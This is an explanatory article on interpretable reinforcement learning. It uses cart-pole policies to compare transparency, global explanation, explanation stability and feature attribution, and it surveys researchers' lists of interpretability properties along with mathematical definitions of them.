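# What makes a reinforcement learning policy interpretable: transparency, global explanation, stability and feature attribution

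## Policies, and what it means to interpret one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and inspecting the network's weights reveals very little about how the agent will behave. Interpretable reinforcement learning aims to produce policies that people can read or, failing that, trustworthy descriptions of policies that they can't. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) gives practical reasons for this. Engineers would like to inspect a policy before they deploy it, and to know whether it relies on meaningful relations or on accidents of its training. Courts and regulators need some way to assign responsibility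 when an autonomous car crashes.

### The cart-pole task

A cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The standard settings come from the *Cart Pole* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. At each step the agent receives the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, then chooses one of the two pushes. Every step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed.

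The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, here all combinations of the four numbers, and A is the set of actions, here left and right. T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, which in cart-pole depends on the physics. R gives the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include the velocities, because the angle alone doesn't show which way the pole is moving. The agent knows neither T nor R at the start.

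The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Researchers often train with a discount and then report the undiscounted sum of rewards, which in cart-pole is the number of steps before the episode ends.

A policy π is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, and stochastic if it assigns probabilities to the actions. Two quantities help to judge a policy: V(s), the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, and Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. Among the standard algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate Q and picks the action with the highest estimate, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly.

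### Four kinds of policy for one task

A cart-pole policy can be as small as one inequality. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a solution from a public leaderboard that pushes the cart right if 3θ + ω > 0 and left otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle, ω is its angular velocity, and positive values mean right. The cart therefore goes right when the pole leans right, unless the pole is already swinging back fast enough. *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to search for a formula from scratch. It found 17.17θ + 1.2ω, which earned the full 1000 points in the paper's longer version of the task. A reader can see directly that the leaderboard rule gives the angle three times the weight of the angular velocity, while the learned formula gives it about fourteen times the weight.

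A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with yes-or-no tests, usually on one measurement each, and every path through the tests ends in a leaf that specifies an action. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) evolved a rule that amounts to a tree with three leaves: if θ > −0.02 and ω > −0.30, push right; otherwise push left. It scored the full 500. The rule does not use the cart's position, so nothing in it steers the cart away from the end of the track, but this evidently did no harm over 500 steps.

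Readable rules are still easy to misread. Shahnazari and colleagues describe their rule as acting when the angular velocity is positive, but it also pushes right while the pole swings left at up to 0.30 radians per second. Vos and Verwer (2024) similarly oversimplify a four-leaf tree when they describe it in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. In all four cases, their description amounts to pushing towards the side on which the pole leans. That policy would need only two leaves, so the angular velocity must affect the action through the exact thresholds, which the description leaves out.

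Programs can mix tests, formulas and intermediate variables. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) includes one that a language model wrote at its first attempt. In outline:

```
if |angle| < 0.1:   action = 0
elif angle > 0:     action = 1
else:               action = 0
```

This program averaged 9.9 points out of 500. The comment beside the first branch reads "take no action", but cart-pole has no such action. The code 0 means a push to the left, so the program pushes the cart left at every step while the pole is nearly upright. After automatic revision, the program became a conventional feedback controller and scored 500. A person who knows the action codes can find this kind of fault in a minute, which is a good part of the practical case for readable policies.

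Programs can also become complicated. The best one in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) is built around the sum 60θ + 3.5ω + x + 0.8v. It multiplies the ω term by 1.8 when the pole is falling away from upright, adds a bias towards repeating the last push, and then applies emergency overrides. Each line has a comment and a clear purpose, but working out the next push by hand takes some time.

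Then there is the neural network. Vos and Verwer's PPO networks have two layers of 64 units, so for cart-pole the computation is

h₁ = tanh(W₁s + b₁), h₂ = tanh(W₂h₁ + b₂), scores = W₃h₂ + b₃,

where s holds the four measurements and the W's and b's are tables of learned numbers. The two scores determine how likely each push is. That makes 4,610 learned numbers and 4,480 multiplications per decision. Other cart-pole networks are larger: the one in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has 38,531 parameters. All of this arithmetic is open to inspection. The trouble is that each measurement feeds all 64 units of the first layer, each of those feeds all 64 of the next, and the tanh function bends the sums on the way. No single weight corresponds to "how much the angle counts", because the effect of one degree of tilt depends on the other three measurements,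 and the values in between have no names.

Whether a person can interpret a policy depends on its size as well as its form. Glanois and colleagues point out that a very deep decision tree can be too hard for a person to understand, while a network with only a few hidden units may be simple enough to work through by hand. Vos and Verwer needed a tree with only four leaves for near-optimal performance on cart-pole. When the pole starts out hanging down and the agent must swing it up, they needed at least 64 leaves, and they concede that even their tree limited to 32 leaves may be too large to interpret completely.

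### Explaining one decision or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, and a global explanation accounts for the policy in every state. For the leaderboard rule, the inequality is the global explanation, and local ones follow by substitution. At θ = 0.05 and ω = 0.10, the sum is 0.15 + 0.10, so the cart goes right, and the angle contributes the larger share. Deriving a global explanation from local ones is much harder, because even a thousand explained decisions don't determine what the policy will do in a new state. This limits methods that score each input's share in a single decision (Shapley values are the best-known example).

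Researchers also distinguish policies that people can read directly from policies that are explained after training. Milani and colleagues call these intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for the intrinsic case, as a passive quality of the model, and use "explainability" for any later procedure that clarifies the model. Usage varies a good deal, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, name the lack of definitions as the field's biggest challenge.

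Post-hoc explanations can be local, like a heat map of the parts of a game screen that affect a move, or global, like a tree fitted to a network's behaviour. Both leave a gap between the explanation and the computation that produced the action. The gap is widest for systems that learn from human examples to write a plausible sentence about each action. Milani and colleagues warn that such sentences may raise people's trust in an agent without being based on how it decides.

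### Distillation and fidelity

Distillation is the standard way to turn a trained network into something readable. The researcher lets the network act and records each state and the action it took. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses these records as labelled data to fit a surrogate, which is a tree, formula or program that predicts the action from the state. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* used 750 cart-pole episodes from a DQN to train trees of various depths. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) reduced a PPO network to about two rules with roughly three terms each, and one of the resulting policies did not use the cart's velocity.

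The choice of action matters more in some states than in others. Either push works when the pole is upright and still, but the wrong push at 11 degrees ends the episode. VIPER, a distillation method that Milani and colleagues describe, therefore samples states according to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap between the policy's expected return and the expected return after the worst available action. This concentrates the tree's few leaves on states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

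Fidelity measures how well the surrogate π̂ matches the original π. With discrete actions it is the share of test states in which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of states sᵢ with π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)) / N.

The score depends on the choice of N states. These normally come from the original policy's own episodes, so a high score is weak evidence about situations that policy never encountered.

Fidelity also differs from return. When θ = 0.05 and ω = −0.20, the pole leans right but is swinging back. The leaderboard rule gives 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 and pushes left, while Shahnazari and colleagues' rule pushes right, yet both rules solve the task. Ding and colleagues' imitation experiments show the same pattern, though the policy they imitated was a hand-written controller rather than a network. One of their cart-pole trees matched only 84.1% of the controller's actions and still averaged 500 points.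 On Lunar Lander, a harder task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, two kinds of tree each matched about 78% of actions, but one averaged a return of 151 and the other −127. Returns varied widely between runs, but fidelity did not reflect the difference between these averages.

Milani and colleagues note that even a high-fidelity surrogate explains the approximation rather than the original policy. Ding and colleagues repeated the distillation with the same data and settings and got trees with different structures and rankings of the inputs. On Lunar Lander, the average distance between the weights of two such trees of one type was 0.50 by their measure, compared with 0.92 for a random tree. They conclude that current methods of imitating an agent with trees are unsuitable for interpreting the original agent.

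That conclusion is weaker if the engineer discards the network and deploys the surrogate. The tree is then the policy and can be read directly, and its return matters more than how closely it matches the discarded network. Much of the literature shifts between these two uses of distillation with little notice, so it is worth checking which one a given result is meant to support.

### Readable formulas over unreadable inputs

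All the cart-pole policies so far start from four quantities with plain physical meanings. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (2019) starts from camera images instead. A convolutional network turns the pixels into estimates of x, v, θ and ω. A textbook linear control law, u = −Kσ, then computes the force u from the vector σ of those estimates and a table K of fixed gains. The control law is as readable as the earlier policies, but it covers only the last step. If the network's estimate of the angle drifts with the lighting or the background colour, the cart will go the wrong way even though the formula still looks sensible.

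Glanois and colleagues treat intelligible inputs as a precondition for understanding a policy's decisions. They hold that a simple model is not understandable part by part if its features are complex and highly engineered. For video games, Kohler and colleagues ask for policies over objects rather than pixels. The difficulty then lies in extracting the objects, but a person can at least check the extracted objects against the screen. Vos and Verwer avoided the issue by testing only on tasks whose inputs are already meaningful, which is common in this literature and makes the results look somewhat more general than they are.

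### How the surveys divide the field

Glanois and colleagues group methods by which component they make readable: the inputs, the models of transitions and rewards, or the decision-making itself. Milani and colleagues group them by what an explanation describes. Their "feature importance" category covers the immediate context of single actions. "Learning process and MDP" covers the training experiences or parts of the decision process that led to the behaviour, and "policy-level" covers behaviour over the long run. Saulières (2026), in a review also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies more than 250 papers by what the method explains (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how it explains it.

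The schemes classify readable policies differently. Milani and colleagues put decision-tree policies under feature importance, since a tree shows which inputs led to each action. Saulières puts them at the level of the policy, arguing that the readable policy is the main product and that explanations of single actions follow from it. Saulières's placement seems more natural for a policy that someone can read in full. Saulières counts 88 works that aim for an interpretable policy, of which 54 learn one directly and 34 use a surrogate. Decision trees are the most common form and equations the least common.

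## The lists of properties researchers have proposed

Surveys classify methods by what they explain, but they don't settle which properties a policy must have for people to consider it readable. Several research groups have proposed lists of these properties. The lists overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests, mostly because each group was trying to solve a different problem.

### The linear policy as a common starting point

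Two of the groups start from a linear rule over a few meaningful inputs, like the cart-pole rule that pushes right if 3θ + ω > 0. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, give three reasons why such policies are easy to interpret: the coefficients summarise the whole policy, each coefficient states how much one feature influences the action, and the same explanation holds for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, write about classifiers rather than policies, but they praise linear regression for similar reasons: its inputs correspond to actual measurements, each parameter gives a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions are added together.

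A linear policy therefore has four attractive properties. A person can follow the computation from input to action (transparency). One explanation covers every state (global explanation). Similar states get similar explanations (explanation stability), simply because the explanation never changes. Every input has a number that measures its influence (feature attribution). These four properties are useful for comparing the lists, though no researcher appears to have published exactly these four as a list. Wabartha and Pineau's remark about linear policies comes closest, but they go on to propose different properties, both in the 2024 paper and in its 2023 workshop version, *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

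Linear policies do well on some benchmarks, but Wabartha and Pineau consider them too inflexible for more complex tasks. More powerful policies don't automatically have all four properties, so the designer has to choose which to keep.

### Whole models, parts and training

Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) in response to papers that called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. In the version later published in *Communications of the ACM*, Lipton describes interpretation as an underspecified task with diverse and sometimes non-overlapping motives. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) summarises those motives as trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Lipton distinguishes these reasons for wanting an interpretable model from the properties a model might have.

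The properties fall into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation covers whatever else one can learn from the model. Lipton divides transparency into three levels.

- **Simulatability** applies to the entire model. A person can take in the whole thing and, given some input, reproduce its output with reasonable accuracy in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** applies to the components. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
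- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training algorithm. An example would be a proof that training converges.

The cart-pole inequality is both simulatable and decomposable. Vos and Verwer's 32-leaf tree for the swing-up task is decomposable because every test compares a physical quantity with a threshold, but few people could hold the whole tree in mind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out more generally that a model made of simple rules is not simulatable if it has a very large number of them.

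Later authors have changed the meaning of the third level. Both *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) take algorithmic transparency to mean that a person can inspect the procedure from input to output, which makes it a weaker form of simulatability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow in Lipton's original sense. A person may be able to simulate by hand any one of the differing trees that Ding and colleagues got from repeated distillation, but an engineer who retrains the policy every month can't predict from the training procedure which tree it will produce.

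*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the three levels to policies and requires a policy to meet only one of them to count as interpretable. In practice, the survey focuses on decomposability. It checks whether the parts into which a method splits the problem are individually simulatable or make the choice of action more transparent.

A year after Lipton, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that the right notion of interpretability depends on the task. For example, an engineer screening a policy for dangerous behaviour needs a global account of it, while an operator with ten seconds to override one odd decision needs a short local explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Experts can do the actual job, lay people can do a simplified version,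 or researchers can use a formal proxy such as model size. Their scheme is for testing claims of interpretability and doesn't list properties a model should have. Wabartha and Pineau cite it to explain why a single definition might not be enough.

### Explanations that contradict their neighbours

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola complained more specifically that the popular explanation methods of the time explained each prediction separately and never compared the explanations of nearby inputs, so the results were unstable and often contradictory. In cart-pole, such a method might attribute a rightward push to the pole's angle when the tilt is 2.0 degrees and to the cart's position when the tilt is 2.1 degrees, although the network behaves almost identically in the two states.

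"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" proposes three properties for explanations: explicitness, faithfulness and stability. An explicit explanation is immediate and understandable. A faithful explanation gives features relevance scores that reflect their true importance. A stable explanation is consistent across similar inputs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola keep the form of a linear model but let the coefficients depend on the input. If the coefficients can change completely from one input to the next, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a training penalty that makes the model behave, near each input, like a linear model with nearly constant coefficients. They acknowledge that the resulting model is simple locally but not globally. Theirs is the first list to name stability, but they deliberately gave up on a global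 explanation because global simplicity would sacrifice too much of the model's capacity.

Their formal definition also requires the features to be few and interpretable. Pixels are neither, so for images they have the model learn higher-level concepts. These concepts should preserve the relevant information, overlap little and have an immediate meaning for a person.

Faithfulness is hard to test because the true importance of a feature is rarely known. The usual substitute is to remove the feature and measure how much the prediction changes. This makes sense for the digit images, tabular data and criminal risk scores in their experiments, where each prediction stands alone. In reinforcement learning, a changed action leads to a different next state and different later decisions, and a single-step removal test doesn't measure these later effects.

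### Policies that switch between simple rules

Wabartha and Pineau address a problem with a common kind of neural network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A reader could in principle interpret the policy region by region, but there are far too many regions in practice. Even a small network used around 950 different linear functions in an episode of 1,000 steps, so a typical explanation applied to only one step.

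They propose instead that a policy should choose at each step among a few linear sub-policies, and list six properties such a policy should ideally have.

1. **Sub-policy transparency:** the computation from input to action within a sub-policy is easy to understand.
2. **Assignation transparency:** the computation that picks the sub-policy is easy to understand.
3. **Separation:** the policy uses a single sub-policy at each step, during training as well as evaluation.
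4. **Counterfactual reasoning:** a person can compare the chosen sub-policy with the others that were possible.
5. **Generalization:** the sub-policies carry over to similar inputs.
6. **Causality:** a person can justify the causal influence of each feature on success in the task.

A cart-pole agent that starts with the pole hanging down might have one sub-policy for swinging it up and another for balancing it. Sub-policy transparency lets a reader see how the agent balances the pole, but only assignation transparency shows when it switches from swinging to balancing, which may well be where it goes wrong. Separation rules out mixing sub-policies, which an earlier architecture by Akrour and colleagues (2018) allowed. Its soft choice among sub-policies could produce an action that no single sub-policy describes. Counterfactual reasoning is practical only if there are few alternatives. Generalization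 directly addresses the problem of the network with 950 linear functions.

This division improves on Lipton's levels for policies of this type because it separates two computations that "transparency" would otherwise treat as one. Wabartha and Pineau's own architecture, the HyperCombinator, has four of the six properties but lacks assignation transparency and causality.

### Lists for safety and for comparing controllers

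Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, were thinking of people who supervise autonomous vehicles, robots or medical devices and have to tell whether an agent is malfunctioning. Tools from ordinary machine learning explain static decisions one at a time, they argue, whereas an agent's action affects what it will face later and trades immediate reward against long-term risk. They want five things:

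- global explanations of behaviour across the state space, especially for users who don't know reinforcement learning
- local explanations of the agent's reasoning at particular time steps
- ease of reading, preferably in natural language
- fidelity to the agent's actual policy, which tests should confirm
- an analysis of how decisions change when someone attacks the agent, to expose its vulnerabilities

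Developers should also be able to use the explanations to debug, test and patch a policy. In 2025 Shefin and colleagues knew of no tool that met all these needs.

Transparency in the strict sense is absent here, because Shefin and colleagues' method works without access to the policy's internal structure. It summarises the agent's behaviour as a graph of abstract states and actions, with separate estimates of future reward and future risk. The graph can be readable even when the network is not, so fidelity has to be an explicit requirement. Wabartha and Pineau can leave fidelity out because their explanation is part of the policy.

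Adversarial analysis is a separate requirement from explanation stability, though the two seem similar, and they can conflict. If a small malicious change to the sensor readings makes the agent choose a different action, a good explanation should change too, because an unchanged one would hide the vulnerability.

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) distilled networks into a handful of regions, each with a linear rule, and wanted to show that the result was easier to understand than an ordinary decision tree. Model size alone seemed too crude a measure, since a thousand simple but arbitrary rules may explain less than a few complicated ones that match the physics. Studies with people are costly, specific to one audience and potentially biased. So the researchers wrote a questionnaire of 15 questions, with descriptions of what merits a score of 5, 3 or 1, and had six language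 models fill it in. A final question is which of two models is better.

Seven of the questions draw on the checklist in *Human-Friendly Explanations Checklist for Reinforcement Learning* (Contreras Olivas and Martinez-Villaseñor, 2025). They cover robustness, bias, transferability, human comprehensibility, transparency, selectivity and whether the explanation helps a user act. The other eight are specific to controllers and include whether the regions match physical regimes, whether a failure would be easy to diagnose, and whether the numbers of regions and parameters are justified.

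"Robustness" and "stability across regions" are different properties. In this rubric, "robustness" means explanation stability, and an explanation gets the top score if it does not change under slight perturbations. "Stability across regions" means that the policy's actions should generally be similar in neighbouring regions. The cart-pole inequality has perfect explanation stability, but its action jumps from full left to full right at the boundary.

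Averaging all 15 of the rubric's questions also gives too much weight to size, the measure that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had set out to supplement. At least four of the questions lower a model's score for having too many pieces, and two of those have nearly identical descriptions of the lowest score. The judges score robustness from a description of the task and the text of the model, without seeing any perturbation results.

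### The lists side by side

The table places each requirement under the property it comes closest to. Doshi-Velez and Kim have no row because they proposed ways to evaluate interpretability rather than properties of a model.

| List | Transparency | Global explanation | Explanation stability | Feature attribution | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Simulatability, decomposability | Simulatability | None | Decomposability, in part: a linear coefficient has a meaning of its own | Algorithmic transparency, in the sense of training |
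| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Explicitness, in part: it concerns the explanation more than the computation | None, by choice | Stability | Relevance scores, which faithfulness checks | Faithfulness as a test of truth |
| Wabartha and Pineau | Sub-policy transparency, assignation transparency, separation | Sub-policy and assignation transparency together | Generalization, in part: explanations can change abruptly between sub-policies | Sub-policy transparency, if the sub-policies are linear | Counterfactual reasoning, causality |
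| Shefin and colleagues | None | Global explanations | None | None: local explanations score actions, not features | Fidelity, ease of reading, adversarial analysis |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Transparency, human comprehensibility, simplicity | Global interpretability | Robustness | Selectivity, in part | Physical coherence, debugging, bias, transferability, smooth actions |

Some of these placements are debatable. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) supports one of them by equating simulatability with a global, holistic understanding of the model. It also treats decomposability, Lipton's second level, as global at the level of modules, so a stricter table would put it in both columns. The feature attribution column has the fewest entries. Only Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat a score for every feature as central to what they want, and they are also the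 ones who give up global explanation.

### What the four properties leave out

The most serious omission is fidelity. The one-line summary that a cart-pole agent always pushes towards the side on which the pole leans is easy to follow, covers all states, never changes, and gives the angle all of the influence. It has all four properties, but it is false of the three-leaf rule that Shahnazari and colleagues evolved, because that rule also depends on the angular velocity. For a surrogate, fidelity has to come first, since the other properties are worth little without it.

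Causality is also missing, and one of its two parts concerns the action. Wabartha and Pineau point out that a feature can help determine which sub-policy applies and still have a coefficient of zero within that sub-policy. Suppose an agent uses one rule near the ends of the track and another in the middle, and the cart's position has a coefficient of zero in both. Moving the cart a few centimetres could still switch the rule and reverse the push.

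The sixth property on Wabartha and Pineau's list also refers to success in the task, and a feature can change a decision without affecting success, as when the pole is upright and still. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) base a general criticism of post-hoc methods on this point in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Most of these methods look for the features that reproduce the agent's actions. They argue that this explains the neural network more than the agent, and that it can highlight irrelevant features when different outputs earn the same reward.

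People often want to know why an agent took one action rather than another, and none of the four properties covers such counterfactual comparisons. Transparency helps, because a reader can put different numbers into a formula and see how the action changes. But the formula gives only the next action, and whether the other push would have kept the pole upright depends on the physics as well as the policy. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (2025) applies a framework from supervised learning that gives counterfactuals equal standing with reasons and confidence. The four properties also leave out confidence, meaning how sure the agent is.

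Contreras Olivas and Martinez-Villaseñor's checklist includes correctness, causality and contrastiveness, along with "why not" questions. None of these is among the questions that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adopted. They measure fidelity separately, as the error between the surrogate's actions and the network's, but they don't evaluate causality or contrastiveness.

### The objection that the lists are subjective

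Many of these authors concede that interpretability depends partly on the reader. Wabartha and Pineau say so after presenting their six properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still describes the concept as ill-defined and often subjective in 2026. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as its reason for not offering a formal metric, and adds that scores on such a metric might vary with the environment.

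A stronger objection is that researchers judge their methods by criteria they wrote themselves. Wabartha and Pineau listed six properties and then designed an architecture to satisfy as many of them as possible. Several questions in Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' rubric are about regions of the state space, which their method produces. This doesn't make the lists wrong, and Wabartha and Pineau report failing two of their own tests, but a method's high score on its designers' own list is weak evidence that the method is interpretable.

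Lipton allows that what counts as "simple enough" depends on the person, but argues that human cognition is so limited that this ambiguity disappears within a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for the extremes, since a single inequality is clearly simpler than a neural network with thousands of weights. The argument is less useful in the middle, where most published comparisons lie, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a tree with 32 leaves is simple enough.

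Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reply that a list of requirements at least gives researchers something to test. They propose numerical measures for faithfulness and stability but assess explicitness only qualitatively, and they admit that giving learned concepts a human meaning is "more subjective". So their reply works for faithfulness and stability but not for explicitness, which depends on the reader more than the other two do.

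Researchers can also measure interpretability by testing people's understanding. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gave people formulas and multiple-choice questions. It measured simulatability by the share of correct answers about a formula's output, and decomposability by the share of correct answers about what happens when one variable changes. The results depend on who takes part, but anyone can repeat the test with a different group. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues against asking people how confident they feel or how well they think they understand, because such ratings reveal users' opinions. It calls for measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent.

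Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use language models as judges to try to get consistency without the expense. Fixed descriptions for the scores and a low sampling temperature should make the answers more repeatable, but they don't show that the answers match what an engineer would find readable. The researchers leave testing agreement with human judges to future work.

The objection also applies much more to some properties than to others. Separation doesn't depend on the reader, because a policy either uses a single sub-policy at each step or it doesn't. Fidelity and explanation stability can be calculated once measures are agreed and test states are chosen. But the first two of Wabartha and Pineau's properties depend on what is "easy to understand", which varies with the reader. A table of coefficients for a robot's joints may be clear to a control engineer but useless to the technician who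 has to decide whether to switch the robot off. A claim that something is easy to understand therefore means little until its author says who the reader is and what the reader has to do.

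## Mathematical definitions of the four properties, and where they conflict

Whether a policy is "easy to understand" depends on the reader, but each of the four properties has a mathematical version that a computer can check or at least estimate. These versions leave out some of what people mean by the words, but they let us prove which properties a policy can have at the same time. A policy with a single switch is enough to show most of the conflicts.

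### A policy with one switch

Suppose an agent observes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses an action u, which could be a force. Its policy is

u = 2x₁ if x₂ < 1, and u = −2x₁ otherwise.

This is about the simplest of the switching policies that Wabartha and Pineau study. Its coefficients, w, are (2, 0) when x₂ is below 1 and (−2, 0) otherwise.

The coefficient of x₂ is zero in both rules, but at x₁ = 0.5, moving x₂ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes u from 1 to −1. Someone who saw only the coefficients would conclude that x₂ has no effect.

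### Transparency and global explanation

A test for transparency can limit the size of the policy's full description or the number of steps it takes to compute one action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure size in bytes and steps in seconds of computing time, as stand-ins for the two sides of Lipton's simulatability. They first rewrite every policy as a plain program that performs one operation after another, so that a network doesn't seem simple just because it runs on fast array software.

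A tree's size can differ greatly from the number of steps it takes to choose an action. A balanced tree with 64 leaves needs six tests to choose an action, but a person has to read all 63 tests to know the whole policy. A cart-pole network does badly on both measures because it uses thousands of learned numbers to choose each action. The switching policy needs one comparison and one multiplication.

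Some training methods include the size limit from the start. Shahnazari and colleagues count the individual tests in a list of rules and search for the policy with the highest value of

average return − λ × number of tests.

With λ = 5, for example, an additional test has to raise the score by at least five points. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) instead limits its programs to a depth of four. According to its theory, deeper programs make stronger policies, but they are also longer and harder to read.

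A global explanation is a single description g that matches the policy π throughout some set of states D:

|g(s) − π(s)| ≤ ε for every s in D,

where ε is the error the reader will tolerate. For discrete actions, g and π simply have to agree. The definition also needs a size limit on g, because without one the network's own table of weights would count as a perfect global explanation. It follows that any policy with a short enough full description is its own global explanation, with no error at all. A limit on steps doesn't guarantee this. A lookup table with a million rows takes one step to use, but nobody can take in the whole of it.

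D can contain all states or only those the policy visits, and this choice can greatly change how accurate an explanation is. Suppose the agent with the switching policy visits only (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 2). The action is 1 in both states, so "always choose u = 1" is a perfect global explanation if D contains only visited states. If D contains all four combinations of those values, the explanation is correct for only two of them. If a disturbance sent the agent to (0.5, 2), the explanation would give the wrong action.

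Distillation adds another possible D, the states that the surrogate visits when it is in control. Kohler and colleagues compare behaviour cloning, which trains the surrogate on states that the original policy visits, with DAgger, which also collects states that the surrogate reaches and labels them with the original policy's actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits its surrogates to the states that the original policy visits and evaluates fidelity on those states. This is a sensible way to describe the original agent, but a surrogate that makes a few early mistakes may soon leave those states.

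### Explanation stability

Let E(s) be the explanation of the action in state s, written as a list of numbers. The explanation is stable within radius r if there is a constant L such that

‖E(s) − E(s′)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖ whenever ‖s − s′‖ ≤ r.

The double bars denote distance. This is called a local Lipschitz bound, and a small L means the explanation changes slowly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed such a bound in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) to measure how much explanations differ between neighbouring inputs.

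If the switching policy's coefficients are the explanation, the explanation changes by 4 between (0.5, 0.99) and (0.5, 1.01). These states are 0.02 apart, so the ratio is 200. For two states ten times closer together on either side of the switch, the ratio is 2,000. It grows without limit as the states get closer, so no finite L works.

Whether a test detects this depends on the details of the definition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let both r and L vary from state to state. At x₂ = 0.99, for example, a radius of 0.005 doesn't reach the switch, so L = 0 works. The policy therefore satisfies their formal definition everywhere except at x₂ = 1. Their experiments use a stricter test, which fixes the radius and searches inside it for the worst ratio. They also offer a weaker version that compares only the states in a finite sample. If the sample consists of the four states that combine x₁ = ±0.5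 with x₂ = 0 or 2, the worst ratio is only 4/2 = 2, which doesn't reveal the switch.

The ratio also depends on the units. If x₂ is a length and an engineer records it in centimetres instead of metres, the ratio of 200 becomes 2. Comparisons between policies therefore make sense only if researchers scale the measurements in the same way.

A worst-case measure may also be too strict. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) defines astuteness as the probability that two randomly drawn states, no more than r apart, have explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between the states. Suppose x₁ stays fixed, x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and r = 0.02. Only about 0.5% of the close pairs lie on opposite sides of the switch, so the switching policy has an astuteness of about 99.5%,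 even with λ = 0.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) also distinguishes measures that average over pairs of inputs from measures that take the largest difference. An average is reasonable if the agent rarely comes near a switching point. But some controllers stay near their switching points, so most of their explanations come from the states where explanations are least stable.

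### Three meanings of "stable"

Explanation stability is easy to confuse with two other properties. One is low variance of return, which means that a policy earns about the same reward in every episode or training run. The other is closed-loop stability, a control engineering term which means that the policy and its environment, acting on each other, settle down again after a small disturbance.

Explanation stability and closed-loop stability are independent. Suppose the next value of x₁ is x₁ − 0.25u. The linear policy u = −2x₁ has a stable explanation, since its coefficients never change, but it makes x₁ grow by half at every step. Now suppose instead that the effect of the action reverses when x₂ reaches 1, so that the next value of x₁ becomes x₁ + 0.25u. The switching policy then halves x₁ at every step on both sides of the switch, so the control is stable even though the explanation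 jumps.

Variance of return is also distinct from the stability of explanations. If the environment has no randomness and every episode starts in the same state, a deterministic policy earns the same return each time, however erratic its explanations are.

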